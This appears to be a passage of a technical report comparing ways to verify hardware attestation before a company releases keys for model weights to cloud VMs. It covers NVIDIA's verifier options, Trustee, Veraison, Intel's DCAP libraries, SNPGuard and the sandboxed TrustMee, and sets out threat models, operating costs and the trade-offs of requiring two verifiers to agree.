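NVIDIA has published two versions of its comparison, one rating Trust Outpost's network dependence as "Low" and the other as "None". "Low" is the safer assumption, because stored revocation data goes out of date and someone has to replace it.

In NVIDIA's sample code, a developer switches from the managed to the hybrid arrangement by changing a setting from remote to local and giving the addresses of the manifest and revocation services. This changes trust more than such a small edit suggests, because the local verifier both collects and appraises the evidence. NVIDIA describes the arrangement as "on-device verification", so in the company's case the verifier would run inside the rented VM. The near-copy could include a false verifier that always reports success. The company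 can rely on a local verdict only if the processor's evidence shows that the VM runs the genuine verifier. Otherwise, it has to send the GPU's evidence to a verifier outside the data centre.

NVIDIA labels its managed arrangement "Most Secure", citing infrastructure it runs itself, automatic updates to certificates and policies, and audit trails. These protect against a customer's own mistakes, such as forgetting to update a policy. A dishonest operator who can tamper with a verifier in the VM also can't reach NRAS. But none of the listed benefits protects the customer from a stolen NRAS signing key, a rogue NVIDIA employee or a government order to approve a particular machine, and the managed arrangement is the weakest of the three against those threats. All three fail if NVIDIA certifies a false device or signs a bad manifest.

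The local verifier also needs upkeep. On 24 March 2026 NVIDIA deprecated the Python version and directed users to a newer C++ toolkit. Support for the old version ended on 15 September, so customers had less than six months to move.

### Veraison, Intel's libraries and SNPGuard

Veraison is an open-source framework for building verifiers. It handles only appraisal, so a company using it would need a separate key broker. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues note that Trustee runs its 11 platform-specific verifiers inside the main verifier process, while Veraison runs each plugin as a separate process. A crash or break-in in a Veraison plugin is therefore easier to contain. The two projects have influenced each other's formats. For example, Trustee's tokens store the evidence under a field named `ear.veraison.annotated-evidence`.

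Intel's DCAP libraries take a TDX or SGX quote and Intel's collateral from a program, and check only the signature, certificates and patch status. The program still has to decide whether the VM's measurements are acceptable. Trustee uses the quote verification library for Intel machines, and Intel's audit tool for Trust Authority also relies on Intel's SGX libraries.

The independent Rust library `dcap-qvl` can replace Intel's library. Timings by Sadri Sinaki and colleagues imply that Trustee answers requests about three times as fast with it. Rust also makes memory errors less likely.

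SNPGuard is a set of open-source tools for AMD SEV-SNP. It helps a customer build a VM whose launch measurement covers the kernel as well as the firmware, calculate the expected measurement, and verify the attestation report. One workflow leaves the disk readable but protects it against changes, and the other keeps the disk encrypted until the VM passes attestation. The customer has to control how the VM launches, so SNPGuard suits a company's own AMD servers better than a cloud such as Azure, where Microsoft's paravisor starts first. The customer would need another tool to attest the GPU.

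### Evidence that names its own checking code

A company that runs its own verifier also takes on the risk of parsing bugs. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues note that Trustee's verifiers link large C and C++ libraries such as OpenSSL. OpenSSL's certificate parser has had flaws that let attackers run their own code. A bug in the parser for a platform the company never uses could expose the results for the platforms it does use.

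TrustMee, an extension to Trustee, moves this code into a sandbox. The checking code for each platform is a WebAssembly component, a small program in a format that browsers also use to run untrusted code. A machine sends its evidence with the name of the component that can check it. TrustMee downloads the component if necessary, runs it with a limit on computation, and applies the company's policy to the output. It then signs a result that includes the component's hash and, if the component is signed, the signer's public key. Unsigned components and those from unknown signers get no network access.

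The team tested TrustMee with five kinds of evidence. Three came from hardware: AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Intel SGX. The other two were Kata's policy on permitted containers and a trace of the path a program took through its code. The team did not test NVIDIA GPU evidence, so someone would have to write a component for it.

The researchers measured the time from request to signed result, without network delays, averaging 50 runs per setting:

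| Evidence | Compared with Trustee's existing verifier | Compared with the same library outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | 3.67 times as long | Not reported separately |
| AMD SEV-SNP, with cryptography outside the sandbox | 1.47 times as long | Not reported separately |
| Intel TDX | 3.3% faster | 3.17 times slower |
| Intel SGX | 6.7% faster | 2.7 times slower |

The Intel results look better than they are, because TrustMee replaced Intel's library with the faster Rust one. The sandbox itself roughly triples the time, but a company that starts ten VMs a day would not notice the delays. With the cryptography moved outside the sandbox, the AMD check took less than 3 milliseconds longer than Trustee's, which implies that even the slower version added less than 20. The first use of a component also requires compiling it, which took about half a second for AMD and a quarter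 of a second for Intel.

The relying party still has to decide which components to accept. The data centre's operator could write a component that ignores the evidence and always reports the company's approved measurements. TrustMee would run it safely and sign a result that included its output. Only the component's hash or signer would reveal this, so a policy that checked the measurements but not the component would release the weights.

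The policy also has to come from the company's configuration, because a malicious component could label its evidence as TDX evidence to get the TDX policy. Accepting one exact hash gives the most control but requires a policy change after every update. Accepting any component from a known signer, such as Intel, avoids this but leaves the choice of version to the signer. In both cases, a bug in an approved component can still produce wrong answers for its own platform, and TrustMee cannot detect that. The sandbox could also fail, since its compiler has had two known flaws that could have let a program escape on ordinary server processors.

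### What it costs to run one

The largest cost is staff time. NVIDIA's Appendix D requires staff to take new measurements and get a policy change approved after updates to the guest image or the inference server (the program that runs the model). After an update to Trustee or the key store, staff have to run attestation tests that should pass and others that should fail. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists 13 events that the operating instructions must cover, from a restarted server to an emergency stop of all key releases.

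If the company is late adding a new reference value, healthy machines fail attestation, and if it is late removing an old one, a VM with a known flaw keeps passing. NVIDIA recommends keeping old values for rollback, but the company should store them outside the active list until it needs them, or an attacker could start the old version and pass attestation.

In return, the company decides when to reject an old patch level or a particular processor family, and no vendor can relax those rules without the company's knowledge. The company can also read the verifier's source code and build the version it runs. To get a false approval, someone would have to break into the company's own system, corrupt the collateral, or forge the hardware evidence.

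Running its own verifier is probably worth the work for a company whose main asset is its model weights, particularly for the processor's evidence, because the tools are mature and the company has to supply the application's measurements anyway. GPU evidence is harder to verify in-house because NVIDIA supplies the expected measurements whichever verifier compares them. A small team that would leave Trustee's default release policy in place is better off with a hosted verifier and a strict policy in its own broker.

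### Requiring two verifiers to agree

The company could also release the key only when its own verifier and a hosted one both approve the machine. Neither a signing key stolen from Intel nor a parsing bug in Trustee would then be enough on its own to get the key released. The broker would have to confirm that both results contain the same VM public key. Otherwise an attacker could combine an approval for a healthy VM with a false approval for another.

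Agreement helps only with errors that the two verifiers do not share. Suppose each one wrongly approves a bad machine once in 1,000 attempts. These figures are invented. If the errors were independent, both verifiers would be wrong together once in a million attempts. But if a tenth of each verifier's errors came from a source they share, the chance would be:

0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001

That is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if the verifiers were independent. The second verifier would have reduced the risk tenfold instead of a thousandfold.

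A company that combined Trustee with Intel Trust Authority for a TDX machine with NVIDIA GPUs would have several such sources:

| What both verifiers depend on | What both could wrongly approve |
|---|---|
| NRAS, in the default setup of each | A GPU that NVIDIA's verifier should have rejected |
| NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data | A GPU with bad firmware that matches a faulty manifest |
| Intel's certificates and patch ratings | A platform that Intel has rated too highly |
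| Firmware values from the cloud provider | Harmful firmware that the provider has approved |
| The secrecy of the processor's signing key | Evidence that a thief has forged with that key |

For the GPU, both approvals would rest on the same NVIDIA verdict. Switching Intel to its local GPU verifier would make the two comparisons separate, but both would still rely on the same data. An attacker with a stolen hardware key can defeat any number of verifiers, and getting a key can be inexpensive. The security blog Unmitigated Risk puts the cost of the device used in the TEE.fail attack at $1,000.

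The company can choose verifiers that share less code. Trustee and Veraison have separately written code for AMD's reports, so running both would guard against a bug in either. For Intel machines, one verifier could use Intel's library and the other the Rust one. Two people could also independently calculate the reference values from the source code, which would catch a mistake that a second verifier can't detect if both verifiers load the same list.

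Each extra verifier also adds a way for a healthy machine to fail attestation. If two verifiers are each available 99.9% of the time and their outages are independent, both will be working only 99.8% of the time, which doubles the downtime to about 17 hours a year. They could also return different results for a healthy machine if one used Intel's early patch data and the other used the standard data. The broker should withhold the key whenever the results differ and record both results, so that staff can tell a difference in settings from an attack.
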